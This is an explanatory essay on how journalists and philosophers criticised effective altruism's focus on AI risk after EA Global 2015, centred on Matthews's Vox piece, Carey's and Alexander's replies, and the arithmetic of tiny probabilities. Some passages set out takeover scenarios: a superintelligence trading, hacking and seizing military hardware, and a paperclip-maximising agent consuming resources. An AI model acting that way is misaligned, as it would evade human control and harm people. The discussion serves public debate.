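# Press and intellectual critiques of effective altruism's AI focus after EA Global 2015

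## What happened at EA Global 2015, and who criticised it?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find and carry out the ways of helping others that do the most good. It developed in Oxford and the United States from about 2007 and was at first best known for identifying charities that help the world's poorest people. From 31 July to 2 August 2015, a few hundred effective altruists met at Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, for a conference called EA Global. Its main panel was about the danger that artificial intelligence (AI) might one day destroy humanity. Dylan Matthews, a journalist at the news site Vox, attended and wrote that he left worried about the movement's direction. Effective altruists replied within days. In September, the philosopher Amia Srinivasan relayed his report in the London Review of Books and added her own objections.

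The dispute mixed three questions: whether AI would ever become that powerful, whether work on its dangers would then be a good use of charity, and whether effective altruists ignored politics whatever cause they chose. These questions can largely be answered separately. Someone can expect very powerful AI and still think that a donation to AI research in 2015 achieved nothing, and neither view settles whether charity is a poor substitute for political reform.

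### The movement in 2015

In 1972, before effective altruism had any institutions, the philosopher Peter Singer compared a person who spends money on luxuries while people abroad die of poverty to someone who walks past a drowning child to keep their clothes clean. Singer was arguing for a duty to give, and effective altruists added the question of where the money does the most good.

GiveWell, which the former investment analysts Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007, tries to answer that question for global poverty. HuffPost's *Elon Musk To Address 'Nerd Altruists' At Google HQ*, a preview of the conference, mentions a typical result: bed nets that protect sleepers from malarial mosquitoes are a great investment, microloans not so much. In 2014 GiveWell steered $28 million to the charities it recommended. Giving What We Can works on the donors instead. Toby Ord and William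 MacAskill, then graduate students, started it in 2009 to persuade people to give away at least 10 per cent of their future income, and by 2015, according to Srinivasan, in *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, it had collected more than $400 million in pledges. (Pledges, that is, against incomes that many of the young signatories had yet to earn.)

A third organisation, 80,000 Hours, is named after the length of a working life and gives career advice. It became known for "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income. MacAskill argues for this by comparing what a person achieves in a job with what would have happened otherwise, and Srinivasan sets out the arithmetic from MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better* (2015). A doctor in a poor country might save the equivalent of 300 lives over 40 years, but if that doctor had stayed at home, somebody else would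 probably have taken the post and saved most of the same people. A financier who gives $50,000 a year for 40 years gives $2 million. By MacAskill's estimate of $3,400 per life saved through the Against Malaria Foundation, a bed-net charity, that would save about 580 people whom nobody else would have saved. Matt Wage, one of the speakers at the Google conference, had done roughly this. He turned down a postgraduate place at Oxford for a trading job on Wall Street and gave away over $100,000, about half his pretax income, in his first year. By the autumn of 2015 MacAskill had stopped recommending the parts of banking that he thought did direct harm, and 80,000 Hours was recommending hedge-fund trading, consulting and technology start-ups.

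Effective altruism has always included causes besides poverty, such as farm animal welfare. Americans kill over 9 billion farm animals a year for food, nearly all of them raised on factory farms. Campaigns for these animals attract little money, so effective altruists see an opportunity to help.

The term "effective altruism" was chosen in 2011, when Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours needed an umbrella charity so that they could employ staff. *History of effective altruism*, an account on the movement's own forum, reports that 17 people voted on the charity's name. MacAskill recalls in *The history of the term 'effective altruism'* that the shortlist included the words "do-gooder", "utilitarian" and "rational". "Centre for Effective Altruism" won, and the label spread from the charity to the whole movement. The largest pool of money was held outside the charity, by the Facebook co-founder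 Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Their foundation, Good Ventures, ran the Open Philanthropy Project with GiveWell to look for good grants in neglected areas such as criminal justice, factory farming and science funding. The project has since become Coefficient Giving.

### Existential risk and AI risk

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an existential risk, or x-risk, as a risk of human extinction or of some other event that would permanently and drastically curtail humanity's potential, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovered. Possible causes include an asteroid, a plague and runaway climate change. People who give such risks priority usually reason that the disaster would take away the lives of everyone who would have come later as well as the lives of those who die in it, which makes it far worse than one that kills most people and leaves the rest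 to rebuild. How much weight those later lives should carry, and what to do when the chance of preventing the disaster is small, became two of the main points of dispute.

In the 2015 debate, "AI risk" meant the risk that AI more capable than people would cause a catastrophe on that scale, not the risk of lost jobs or biased software. Open Philanthropy thought it plausible that AI systems would match human performance across a wide range of mental tasks some time this century, and that this could go badly through deliberate misuse or a catastrophic accident. An accident would not require malice from the system, because one that plans much better than people and pursues a goal slightly different from the one its makers intended may be very hard to stop. AI safety research aims to make such outcomes less likely, rather than to make AI more capable. The charity mentioned most often was the Machine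 Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit founded in 2000. In *AI and Effective Altruism* (2015), MIRI described itself as the only organisation then specialising in long-term technical research on how to align an AI system's goals with human values. The systems under discussion did not exist. OpenAI had not yet launched, and nobody had invented the transformer, the design used in today's language models.

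### Why AI was on the programme

Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book about what might follow once machines surpass human intelligence, became a bestseller with endorsements from Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, and Bill Gates. Still, few AI researchers worried about safety when 2015 began, according to Conn (2015) in *The AI Wars*, a year-end review for the Future of Life Institute. The institute, a Boston nonprofit, had some interest in describing the year's change in attitudes as sudden, since it had organised much of the work that brought the change about. In January 2015 it held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI, and on 22 January Galef (2015), in *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*, announced a gift from Musk for research on keeping AI beneficial.

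The institute then invited proposals for about $6 million in grants from Musk's money, and nearly 300 teams applied. Open Philanthropy, which had named AI risk a priority in March, followed the selection closely, decided that the good proposals would cost more than the budget allowed, and added $1,186,000. On 1 July the institute announced grants of nearly $7 million for 37 projects. Some teams would try to get AI systems to learn what people want by watching what they do. Others would study the economic effects of AI, or how to keep autonomous weapons under human control. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) reported that the largest grant, £1 million, went to a joint centre of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and a sister institute at Cambridge.

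Musk's money put the subject in the news, but effective altruists already cared about it and had ties to Bostrom's institute that were several years older. *Future of Humanity Institute*, an entry on the effective altruists' forum, dates the institute's founding to 2005, before GiveWell existed. Ord, the co-founder of a charity for the global poor, held a post there and studied existential risk. Nick Beckstead, who took part in the 2011 vote on the movement's name, submitted a doctoral thesis in 2013 on the overwhelming importance of shaping the far future. In the weeks around the conference, a contributor to the forum's *July Open Thread* described the Global Priorities Project, a joint venture between the Centre for Effective Altruism and Bostrom's institute on how to choose between causes. The people in Oxford concerned with poverty and those concerned with extinction therefore overlapped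 to some extent, though this doesn't show how the movement as a whole divided its money and attention. The movement also had doubters. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of effective altruism* lists three posts from summer 2013 in which Peter Hurford, who later published the results of the movement's first survey, explained his scepticism about work on existential risk.

### The conference at Google

Effective altruists held a "Summit" in the San Francisco area in 2013 and 2014. In *Save the date for EA Global in August*, the organisers explained that they had renamed the event for 2015 and split it in three: at Google from 31 July to 2 August, in Melbourne from 14 to 16 August, and at Oxford University's business school from 28 to 30 August. Each event had room for a few hundred people, and the organisers estimated that the movement had several thousand members. The press controversy concerns only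 the Google event.

Google was a reasonable choice of venue. Tyler Alterman, the president of EA Global, told HuffPost that more effective altruists worked there than at any other company. The choice was also somewhat ironic, because Musk had told his biographer that he feared Google's co-founder Larry Page might "produce something evil by accident".

The programme was broad. Speakers included Nick Cooney, who talked about animals, and a co-founder of GiveDirectly, which gives cash to very poor households in East Africa. The author of a book on personal charisma also appeared, and Alterman thought the audience could use the help. Jacqueline Fuller, who directed $100 million a year of Google's giving to education, development and renewable energy, had a featured slot immediately before the AI panel. Staff of the Centre for Effective Altruism pointed this out in their reply to Matthews, *Effective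 altruism is a big tent*.

The best-remembered session was a panel with Musk, Bostrom, Stuart Russell and Nate Soares. Russell, a leading computer scientist, had drafted an open letter urging research on beneficial AI, and Soares was the new head of MIRI. (MIRI's photograph of the stage shows a fifth participant, Daniel Dewey, whom most accounts leave out.) Musk already held that advanced AI was the "biggest existential threat" to humanity. A month earlier, in July, his research programme had funded Bostrom's institute, a project of Russell's and another by a researcher at MIRI. Nobody had hidden this, and the grants had gone through expert review. But an outsider saw a donor and his grantees agreeing, in a technology company's offices, that the most important problem in the world was a technological one.

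In *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), Matthews recalled that the conference was on the record for journalists, and that the organisers changed that rule for later events because of what he wrote. He had expected a movement focused more or less on bed nets, but most of his conversations that weekend were about AI.

### The order of the texts

The main publications of that summer appeared in this order:

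- Early July: *Boston Review* publishes a forum, "The Logic of Effective Altruism", with an opening essay by Singer, eleven responses and a closing reply. The entry for one response, Miklós (2015), in *A Response to Peter Singer*, bears the date 1 July; Pomona College's *Effective Altruism*, a course reading list, dates the whole forum to 6 July.
- 28 July: MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* comes out, three days before the conference opens.
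- 10 August: Vox publishes Matthews's article, *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015). By the next day the trade press had picked it up, in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (2015).
- 11 to 12 August: Ryan Carey, who had announced the launch of the movement's forum the year before, posts *A response to Matthews on AI Risk*.
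- 12 and 13 August: the blogger Scott Alexander publishes two replies, *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) and *Figure/Ground Illusions* (2015).
- 16 August: Jeff Kaufman adds a defence from a different angle, *Pluralism in Effective Altruism* (2015).
- 28 August: MIRI gives its own answer, a few hours before the Oxford conference begins.
- 24 September: the London Review of Books carries Srinivasan's review of *Doing Good Better*, in the issue that a blogger's *Suggested reading* (2015) identifies.

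The *Boston Review* forum cannot be a reaction to the Google conference. *In The Boston Review*, a post by the editors of HistPhil, a blog on the history of philanthropy, discussed the forum on 6 July, more than three weeks before the conference began. The forum's origins go back to a meeting at Stanford on 8 and 9 April, where Singer spoke. Three of the contributors, Paul Brest, Rob Reich and Emma Saunders-Hastings, wrote their pieces after that meeting, according to Stanford PACS's *PACS news / August 1, 2015* (2015). The forum was also not the first attack on effective altruism in print. In November 2013 the head of the charity-rating service Charity Navigator and a co-writer called the movement elitist in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, and MacAskill replied within ten days.

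By the middle of August, critics had made two separate complaints, one about politics and one about AI. Srinivasan made both in a single essay, which is probably why later readers tend to remember them as one. She acknowledges that she relied on Matthews for what happened at Google, so the two best-known articles about the conference both depend on one reporter's account of the event.

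## What did Dylan Matthews argue in Vox?

Matthews was sympathetic to the movement. *How effective altruism went from a niche movement*, which he wrote nine years after first encountering it in 2013, recalls that introduction. Ryan Carey, who wrote the fullest reply on AI, said Matthews had written about half of Carey's favourite press articles on effective altruism. The Vox article begins with Cat Lavigne, one of the organisers, telling a room at Google that everyone in it was trying to figure out how to save the world. Matthews thought the idea behind the movement was powerful and had already saved lives. He praised GiveWell for pushing donors towards evidence, and effective altruists for taking the suffering of farm animals seriously without the "posturing and sanctimony" he associated with PETA, an animal rights group known for its stunts.

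Then he turned to what worried him:

- AI was crowding out global poverty, the cause he thought the movement had started with.
- The calculations that put AI first used probabilities that people had simply made up.
- The members were mostly white, male and from the tech industry, which gave them blind spots.
- The movement was self-congratulatory.
- It was too fond of meta-charity, which means growing the movement or advising donors instead of helping anyone directly.
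- Some attendees called global poverty a "rounding error" compared with the risk of extinction.

The "rounding error" remark is known only from Matthews's account, but staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism did not dispute it. In *Effective altruism is a big tent*, they called it indefensible to dismiss the suffering of the poor. They also borrowed GiveWell's argument that even a donor who cares mostly about the distant future has a reason to help the poor, because people who escape hunger and disease become better educated and more productive. They admitted "some truth" in the charge of self-congratulation.

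Much of the article was about AI. Matthews called the panel with Musk and Bostrom the "most hyped event" of the weekend, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. He attacked the case for AI safety mainly by challenging its arithmetic about future lives, a subject with its own literature. He also raised doubts about the technology, but only for a paragraph.

### The doubts about AI, and Carey's answers

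Carey answered the paragraph point by point in *A response to Matthews on AI Risk*. He was annoyed that Matthews had not raised his doubts with the people he was criticising, who were at the same conference and easy to find.

Matthews was unsure whether human-level AI was possible. Carey replied that the median AI researcher gave even odds that it would arrive by some date between 2035 and 2050. A commenter called Kosta objected that such forecasts had a terrible record. Carey agreed, but said there was nothing much better, and gave a wider range, from the 2010s to a few centuries later, with arrival most likely within the century. Other evidence from the period fits the wider range. In a 2014 survey by Müller and Bostrom, cited on Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex, a sample of the most-cited AI researchers put the chance of human-level AI within a century above 70 per cent. Another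 computer scientist recalls in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* that John McCarthy, a founder of the field, used to say it would take between five and five hundred years. Carey had the stronger case, and Matthews gave up his scepticism about AI in 2026. The surveys did not show, though, whether research done in 2015 would be useful to engineers in 2050.

He also doubted that intelligence would be enough to give a computer control over people. A machine might outthink its makers and still depend on them to keep the power on. Carey answered that intelligence gave humans dominion over animals. He said a superintelligent system could make a fortune in the markets, break into other computers and take over military hardware, and that software was already trading shares and flying drones. The comparison with animals seems weaker than Carey thought. People dominate other species with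 tools and institutions that took many generations to build, and a clever person alone in a forest would have little power over the animals there. The examples are more persuasive, because none of them requires the machine to have a body. When Kosta pressed him, Carey listed fields where he thought machines already beat people, from backgammon to image recognition and driving (driving was a stretch in 2015), and argued that the probability at this step was at least one in a hundred. That claim is modest and probably fair, but it falls well short of showing that a takeover is likely.

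Matthews suggested that AI might stay a tool, like a route planner that gives an answer and leaves a person to act on it, rather than become an agent that pursues a goal by itself. Carey replied that a sufficiently powerful tool would let one person rule everyone else, and that preventing this would also take research. He was right about the danger, but the panel at Google was about machines that escape human control. A dictator with a powerful tool is a different problem, and at least as much a legal one as a technical one. A more direct reply would have been that somebody will build agents because they are useful. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* gives the standard illustration of how an agent could do harm without malice, in which an AI that manages a factory is told to make as many paperclips as possible and converts the Earth into paperclips. Nobody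 expected that exact disaster, but the example shows that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, including resources that people need.

Matthews then asked how anyone would define "friendly", the word then in use for an AI whose goals are good for people. Carey's answer was his weakest, and amounted to saying that nobody knew yet. He wrote that MIRI's researchers had been interested in the question before and would probably return to it once the underlying mathematics had advanced. Another commenter asked whether destroying humanity would count as friendly if all that matters is the total of pleasure minus suffering, and an AI could raise that total by replacing us. The reply in the thread was that values may be impossible to change once somebody has written them into such a system, so it is worth going slowly whatever one's ethics. That is sensible, but it leaves "friendly"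 undefined. Still, this doubt is an odd objection to safety research. If engineers may one day build a very powerful system and nobody can say what goals it should have, that is a reason to have people working on the question.

### Could safety research defeat itself?

Finally, Matthews found it hard to think of anything to do about AI risk except more AI research, which "might increase the likelihood of the very apocalypse this camp frets over". Carey replied that people worried about AI were already briefing politicians and rallying researchers, and that some were working on strategy and on forecasting the technology. Within research, he said, the aim had for years been to advance safety techniques faster than the systems' raw power. He mentioned a recent talk in which Stuart Russell wanted more work on inverse reinforcement learning (learning people's wishes by watching them) and less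 on fine-tuning deep neural networks. Carey thought it would be very strange if all these activities made a catastrophe more likely.

This refutes the claim that more AI research was the only option. The worry behind the claim is harder to dismiss, because researchers can put safety ahead of capabilities only if they can tell the two apart. A system that is better at working out what its users want is safer, and it is also a better product. Something like this happened with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the ratings train the model to give better ones. Safety researchers helped develop the technique, which then helped turn language models into commercial chatbots.

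Talking to powerful people about the danger can backfire too. In December 2015, four months after the panel, Musk and others founded OpenAI, partly out of fear of what AI might do in the wrong hands, and it became one of the companies racing to build the most capable systems. Of Matthews's doubts about AI, his worry that efforts to reduce the risk could backfire has held up best, though these cases don't establish that the worriers did more harm than good, because nobody knows how fast the field would have moved otherwise.

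### How much doubt is too much?

Carey also complained more generally that Matthews had argued for uncertainty and then behaved as if he had argued that the chances were vanishingly small. In Carey's view, a person who is merely uncertain should guess closer to 50 per cent.

That reasoning is a little hasty. Suppose that safety work pays off only if five things are true: human-level AI is possible, intelligence brings power, the system acts as an agent, its goals go wrong unless somebody intervenes, and research can help. If each has even odds, the chance that all five are true is one in 32, or about 3 per cent. The numbers are only for illustration, and the five conditions are not really independent. For example, the goals are more likely to go wrong if nobody can define "friendly". Three per cent is far below a half, but it is enormously larger than the figures in Matthews's article, which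 had 17 or more digits after the decimal point, so Carey was right on the main point. Someone could have doubts this large and still support paying some people to work on the problem, though this estimate doesn't show how much a single donation would achieve.

Kosta questioned the weakest part of the case when he asked for evidence of a "credible chance" of changing the outcome. Carey called this a harder question. He listed the best achievements so far as some theoretical results, a popular book, millions of dollars from "eccentric billionaires", the support of dozens of experts, and meetings with officials in Britain and Germany. He thought this was great for such a young field, but admitted that none of it yet showed the path to a friendly AI. One reader, who had warmed slightly to Carey's other answers, gave this weakness as the reason for not putting AI first.

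Jeff Kaufman had made a sharper version of the point at the conference itself, in a talk he published as *Why Global Poverty?* (2015). He argued that researchers might prove theorems they thought would make AI safer and win the respect of mathematicians, and that everything would still seem to be going well if they had picked the wrong theorems. Some supporters of the field came to share part of this unease. 80,000 Hours' *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* introduces an Oxford researcher who wanted AI safety to keep growing but thought its classic arguments had received too little scrutiny, given the millions of dollars that depended on them. Matthews's own scrutiny in Vox was only a paragraph long, but his questions were reasonable.

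### The objection to meta-charity

Several meta-charities, including Giving What We Can, claimed to move many dollars to the Against Malaria Foundation for every dollar they received. If so, a donor who wants to buy bed nets should pay for fundraising instead of giving directly to the foundation. Matthews warned that, taken too far, this reasoning produces a movement "really good at expanding itself but not necessarily good at actually helping people".

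*EA risks falling into a meta trap*, a post on the movement's forum, explained what was right in his sentence. It described a donor who pays a staff member's salary. The staff member finds volunteer mentors, who advise new university groups, which recruit students, who graduate and give money to GiveWell's charities. The writer, who funded meta-charities, had paid for a version of this scheme. If each of five steps had a 70% chance of working, the whole chain would work about one time in six, and when it did work it would need to multiply the donation sixfold just to match a direct gift. That can still be a good bet, but people tend to overrate such chains because a detailed and plausible story feels more probable than a simple one, even though each added detail can only make it less probable.

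Matthews sees a worse problem when recruits come to believe that recruiting is the best thing they can do. University groups then produce people who start more university groups, and no bed nets are delivered. In college, he had joked about a "Club Club" whose meetings would be entirely about attracting members to Club Club.

A commenter named Stefan thought the danger was overblown. He argued that people are usually biased against indirect work because its results are harder to see, and that much of the progress since the Scientific Revolution came from people who improved how others grew food instead of growing it themselves. He agreed that the recruiting has to stop some day, but said the practical question was how to divide effort now, and he thought early growth deserved a lot of weight. The writer replied that effective altruists were an exception and already found meta-charity more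 exciting than GiveWell's recommendations.

Neither had figures, so the exchange doesn't show who was right about the balance in 2015, and the post denied that the movement was in the trap yet. The objection is still a valid warning about evidence, because a movement can count its new members every month but may wait decades to learn whether they did any good, and it will be tempted to treat growth as a substitute for that knowledge. Kaufman's remedy was to split his own efforts evenly between growing the movement and helping people straight away. He did not believe that an organisation built for growth could later become one built for helping. The post adopted the same split for donations and pointed to GiveWell, which had attracted many donors, including a large foundation, mainly through good research and with little marketing.

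### Where the article went

Carey noted in his reply, a day or two after Matthews's article appeared, that it was already gaining thousands of shares on social media. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's summary led with the charge that white men from the tech industry were pulling the movement away from real problems, but also mentioned that Matthews saw hope in the Humane League, a group that seeks better treatment of farm animals. Philanthropy Daily (2015) quoted the extinction arithmetic and objected that the community as a whole cared about global poverty "an enormous amount". Two weeks later, Earthbound Report (2015) pointed out that the Melbourne conference devoted a session to parasitic worms.

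Few of these readers had been in Mountain View, and they mostly repeated the part about AI. In July 2021, a blogger who admired the complaint about meta-charity came across the article again and reprinted passages from it as *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (2021). The blogger's one addition was "or other animals", in brackets, to Matthews's phrase "actually helping people".

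## Does the case for AI safety rest on tiny chances of saving vast numbers?

Matthews aimed most of his criticism of AI safety at one argument, which multiplies an enormous number of future people by a minute chance of saving them. Nick Bostrom published it in his 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, and people at the Google conference gave Matthews versions of it when he asked why AI mattered more than poverty. Matthews thought that anyone who accepted this reasoning would have to accept almost anything.

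### The sum and its zeros

Matthews led up to Bostrom's figure with a smaller one, in a passage that Boing Boing (2015) reprinted two days later. About 108 billion people have lived so far. If humanity lasts another 50 million years on current trends, the total will be about 3 quadrillion, and everybody born up to 2015 will make up 0.0036 per cent of it. Bostrom went much further by allowing for travel between solar systems and for human minds that run on computers. On those assumptions, he estimated, the future could hold 10^52 lives of a hundred years each. (10^52 is a 1 followed by 52 zeros.)

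Suppose that this estimate has only a 1 per cent chance of being right, and that somebody lowers the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point, which is 10^-20. Multiplying the lives at stake by both numbers gives the expected number of lives saved:

10^52 × 0.01 × 10^-20 = 10^30

Bostrom put the result at a hundred billion times the value of a billion lives, or 10^20 lives, but his own inputs give a figure ten billion times larger. Vox and Srinivasan also misreported his risk reduction of 10^-18 per cent. Vox printed it as 10^-17 per cent, and Srinivasan, who repeated the calculation in September, gave 10^-19 per cent. Vox made a far larger error when it turned Bostrom's "hundred billion times" as many lives into "100 billion more lives".

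None of these slips affects the argument, which is a little worrying in itself. The first number in Bostrom's calculation is so large that the others hardly matter, so even an error of a factor of ten billion makes no difference. An error of that size in the price of bed nets would destroy the case for buying them.

### The wizard and the made-up number

Matthews's first objection was a story, which *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* reprints. A wizard says that humans are about to go extinct unless you give him $10 to cast a spell. You think there is a 10^-17 per cent chance that he is right. By Bostrom's method you should pay, because multiplying even that chance by 10^52 lives gives more people than have ever lived.

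He also objected that the probabilities were "literally just made up". A $1,000 donation to MIRI might cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by 10^-17, saving an expected 10^35 lives, or by 10^-65, saving an expected ten-trillionth of a life. Matthews thought the argument failed unless somebody could tell which figure was right, and he did not believe anybody understood AI well enough to do so.

Strictly speaking, the argument doesn't fail. A donor who cannot tell the two figures apart can average over them. If the larger effect has a one-in-a-billion chance of being the true one, and everything else counts as zero, the donation still saves an expected 10^26 lives. So a donor who doesn't know the number still reaches the same conclusion, and is in the same position as the wizard's victim, who is also fairly sure that the promise is nonsense and pays because the prize is so big.

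Philosophers call the wizard's trick Pascal's mugging. Matthews credited it to Bostrom, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, introduced the name and the puzzle in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*. A common way to make Occam's razor precise is to treat a hypothesis as less probable the longer the computer program needed to describe it. But a short program can describe a gigantic number. In Donald Knuth's notation, 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with about 7.6 trillion threes in it. A mugger who promises to help 3^^^3 people instead of 3^^3 has added only one symbol, so the prize grows far more than the added complexity lowers its probability. Bostrom's 2009 paper, *Pascal's mugging*, presents the puzzle as a dialogue in which Pascal gives his wallet to a mugger who has no gun but offers to perform magic tomorrow, though neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky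 was recommending that anyone pay.

Even someone who trusts the multiplication has a reason to refuse the wizard, because the $10 has other uses. If prizes that large exist, funding research or saving the money until someone offers evidence is probably a better way to win one than paying a stranger who has none. This argument does not by itself justify donating to MIRI, which would still have to show that its chances are better than those of the other things a donor could fund.

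The charge predated August 2015. Earlier that year, a contributor to Edge's *What do you think about machines that think?* accused people who worry about unfriendly AI of the same fallacy and noted that some of the most vocal of them had been the first to identify it.

### Alexander's tornado

In *Stop Adding Zeroes*, Scott Alexander answered the complaint about made-up numbers. He argued that we do know which of the two figures is wrong, because "nothing is ever 10^-66 and you should never use that number". Matthews later recalled him as the most eloquent and persuasive of those who disliked the Vox article.

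He asked readers to imagine that a laboratory is about to switch on a hostile superintelligence. As the lead researcher reaches for the key, a tornado sucks him into the air, a meteorite knocks him onto a roof, and terrorists blow up the building. A newspaper lands on his face. It reports that Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have tied in the 2016 election, and it prints lottery numbers that match the ticket in his pocket. He won the same lottery last week. Alexander gave each event a probability and multiplied them:

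| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| A tornado picks him up in a given second | 10^-12 |
| A meteorite hits him | 10^-16 |
| Terrorists blow him up | 10^-15 |
| Trump faces Sanders in 2016 | 10^-4 |
| The election ends in a tie | 10^-2 |
| He wins the lottery twice running | 10^-16 |
| All of these together | 10^-65 |

Alexander read Matthews's smaller figure as 10^-66, which would make the accident ten times more likely than a useful donation. Matthews's own multiplication implies 10^-65, which makes the two equally likely, so Alexander's joke still works. Alexander also gave a Trump-Sanders election one chance in 10,000, but within a year Trump had won his party's nomination and Sanders had come a respectable second for his. A higher estimate would hardly change the total, but this one shows how easily a clever person can pick a probability that is too small.

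Alexander made that point seriously elsewhere on Slate Star Codex. Claiming one-in-a-million confidence means claiming that you could make a million similar statements and be wrong only about once. At 25 predictions to a page, a million of them would fill about 27 books the length of *War and Peace*. Few people who say "one in a million" about the future of technology have considered what making that many predictions would involve.

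He thought made-up numbers could be useful if they were believable, and gave the case for earning to give as an example. 80,000 Hours estimated that an average doctor gives patients four extra years of healthy life per year of work, while giving 10 per cent of a $150,000 salary to a good charity provides 300. Even if the first estimate were fifty times too low, donating would still do more good. He also gave Matthews the example of a giant asteroid strike. Astronomers know the yearly chance of one fairly well, and it is far greater than 10^-66. Anyone who accepts that chance faces Bostrom's calculation again, without any speculation about computers.

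So Alexander was right that 10^-65 is not a sensible estimate of the chance that a donation helps. But a donation's value also depends on the chance that it does harm. If $1,000 has one chance in a million of preventing a catastrophe and one chance in a million of causing an equally bad one, perhaps by helping somebody build a more capable system, the net effect is zero. Neither probability is absurd, and a slight change in either could make the net effect negative. Someone can therefore believe that the net effect is tiny or negative without being absurdly confident about anything. The comparison with doctors doesn't help here, because nobody seriously suspects that bed nets increase malaria. The asteroid example is a good reason to fund telescopes, but it doesn't help much here either, because looking for asteroids is unlikely to raise the chance of an impact.

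### Did anyone need the tiny odds?

Alexander also wrote that the AI risk movement neither depended on the argument from tiny odds nor used it very often. Yudkowsky, at least, had rejected it. He held that people worried about extinction should not argue from small chances of large effects, because efforts with a middling chance of preventing extinction, if any exist, are always a better choice than efforts with a tiny chance. He also objected that a person who says the conclusion holds however small the probability has stopped caring about the evidence. He said he would not take on a long project with only one chance in 2,000 of success.

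A critic cited a talk about Yudkowsky's institute as a case of Pascalian reasoning, and Yudkowsky responded by going through the talk's figures. The speaker gave AI an 80 per cent chance of arriving eventually, an 80 per cent chance of killing everyone if nobody built safeguards, a 40 per cent chance that people would manage to build them, and a 30 per cent chance that current work would be the reason. Together these multiply to between 7 and 8 per cent. Yudkowsky disputed several of the figures, but said that people start internet companies on odds like that. The critic replied that the last figure should be the chance that everybody survives if the institute gets the money and dies if it doesn't, which is a much stricter condition than the institute having contributed to a good outcome. That chance is presumably well below 30 per cent.

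Carey correctly told Matthews that MIRI had disowned the argument years before. But Matthews had accurately reported the common response he got at the conference, which was that even an infinitesimal change in the odds for 10^52 people would outweigh any reduction in poverty. A commenter on Carey's post, who disagreed with the argument and seems to have been at the event, confirmed that people there "definitely used this reasoning". Matthews then criticised the argument as if it were the best case available for AI safety.

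Carey used a comparison from Robert Wiblin, one of the conference speakers, to show that the case for AI safety can rest on odds that people ordinarily act on. In the 2012 Overcoming Bias post *If elections aren't a Pascal's mugging, existential risk shouldn't be either*, Wiblin estimated that a volunteer in an American presidential campaign has between one chance in 100,000 and one in 10 million of swinging the result. People may doubt that the candidates differ enough to make the effort worthwhile, but nobody calls volunteering a Pascal's mugging.

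The estimate is plausible. *Casting the decisive vote* argues that one vote's chance of deciding an election can't be much lower than one divided by the number of voters, unless the result is a foregone conclusion. With about 130 million people voting, Wiblin's range implies that a volunteer brings in between a dozen and 1,300 extra votes. The lower end is easy to believe, and the upper end would take an exceptional volunteer.

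Wiblin guessed that a talented person who spent a career trying to prevent a global catastrophe had a chance of success ten or a hundred times lower than the campaigner's, which puts it between one in a million and one in a billion. If the catastrophe would kill the 7 billion or so people then alive, the career saves an expected 7,000 lives at the top of that range and seven at the bottom, without counting any of the 10^52 possible future lives. MacAskill's financier, who gives to bed nets for 40 years, saves about 580. On these figures, the comparison between AI safety and malaria is close and could go either way.

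Elections are still an easier case. Officials count the votes, historians know how often close races happen, and a vote for a candidate cannot make that candidate lose. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* uses examples from engineering, such as building inspectors who work to keep collapses to perhaps one per million structures a year. People rightly praise a careful inspector, even though any one inspection will almost certainly make no difference. But inspectors have learned from many collapses what a dangerous building looks like. The researchers at MIRI in 2015 had never seen the kind of machine they were trying to make safe, so they had no such failures to learn from.

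A reader of Overcoming Bias argued that some people will always claim to be saving the world, and that many of them are frauds or overrate themselves. The reader suggested that donors ask for an achievement in mathematics or computer science, which would be easy for a real expert to show and hard for anyone else to fake. That seems a better test than more argument about how small the chances are and how large the numbers.

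### How much do future people count?

Matthews wrote that people worried about AI assume that the unborn count as much as the living. Carey answered that a much weaker assumption is enough. If each of the next dozen generations is the same size as the present one but counts for only a tenth as much, together they count for 1.2 times as much as everyone alive.

That is enough to make the future important, but it only slightly more than doubles the stakes. Bostrom's conclusion requires far more than a dozen generations, so the form of the discount matters a great deal. If every future person counts for a tenth, however distant, 10^52 lives shrink to 10^51 and his conclusion still holds. But if each generation counts for 10 per cent less than the one before it, all future generations together add up to only nine times the present one, even if there are infinitely many. Some philosophers deny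 that it is good to bring happy people into existence, and for them the size of the future population adds little or nothing to the stakes.

David Thorstad, a philosopher then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, accepted the value of future lives but disputed the calculations. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) starts from a more cautious example of Bostrom's, in which a billion people live on Earth for another billion years. That makes 10^16 future lives, so lowering the risk of extinction by one chance in a hundred million should save 100 million of them.

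Thorstad objects that humanity faces the risk of extinction in every century, not just once. Lasting a billion years means surviving ten million centuries, and to have even one chance in a hundred million of doing so, humanity would have to cut the risk to about two in a million per century. Estimates for the present century, by people who take the subject seriously, are often between 15 and 20 per cent. What looks like a minute reduction in risk is therefore, at best, a permanent hundred-thousandfold improvement in safety, which nobody alive can arrange.

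The same reasoning reduces the benefit of surviving this century. If the risk is 20 per cent in every century, humanity can expect about four more centuries on average after surviving this one. With ten billion people living for a hundred years each, that is 40 billion lives, which is around five times the present population but far fewer than 10^52.

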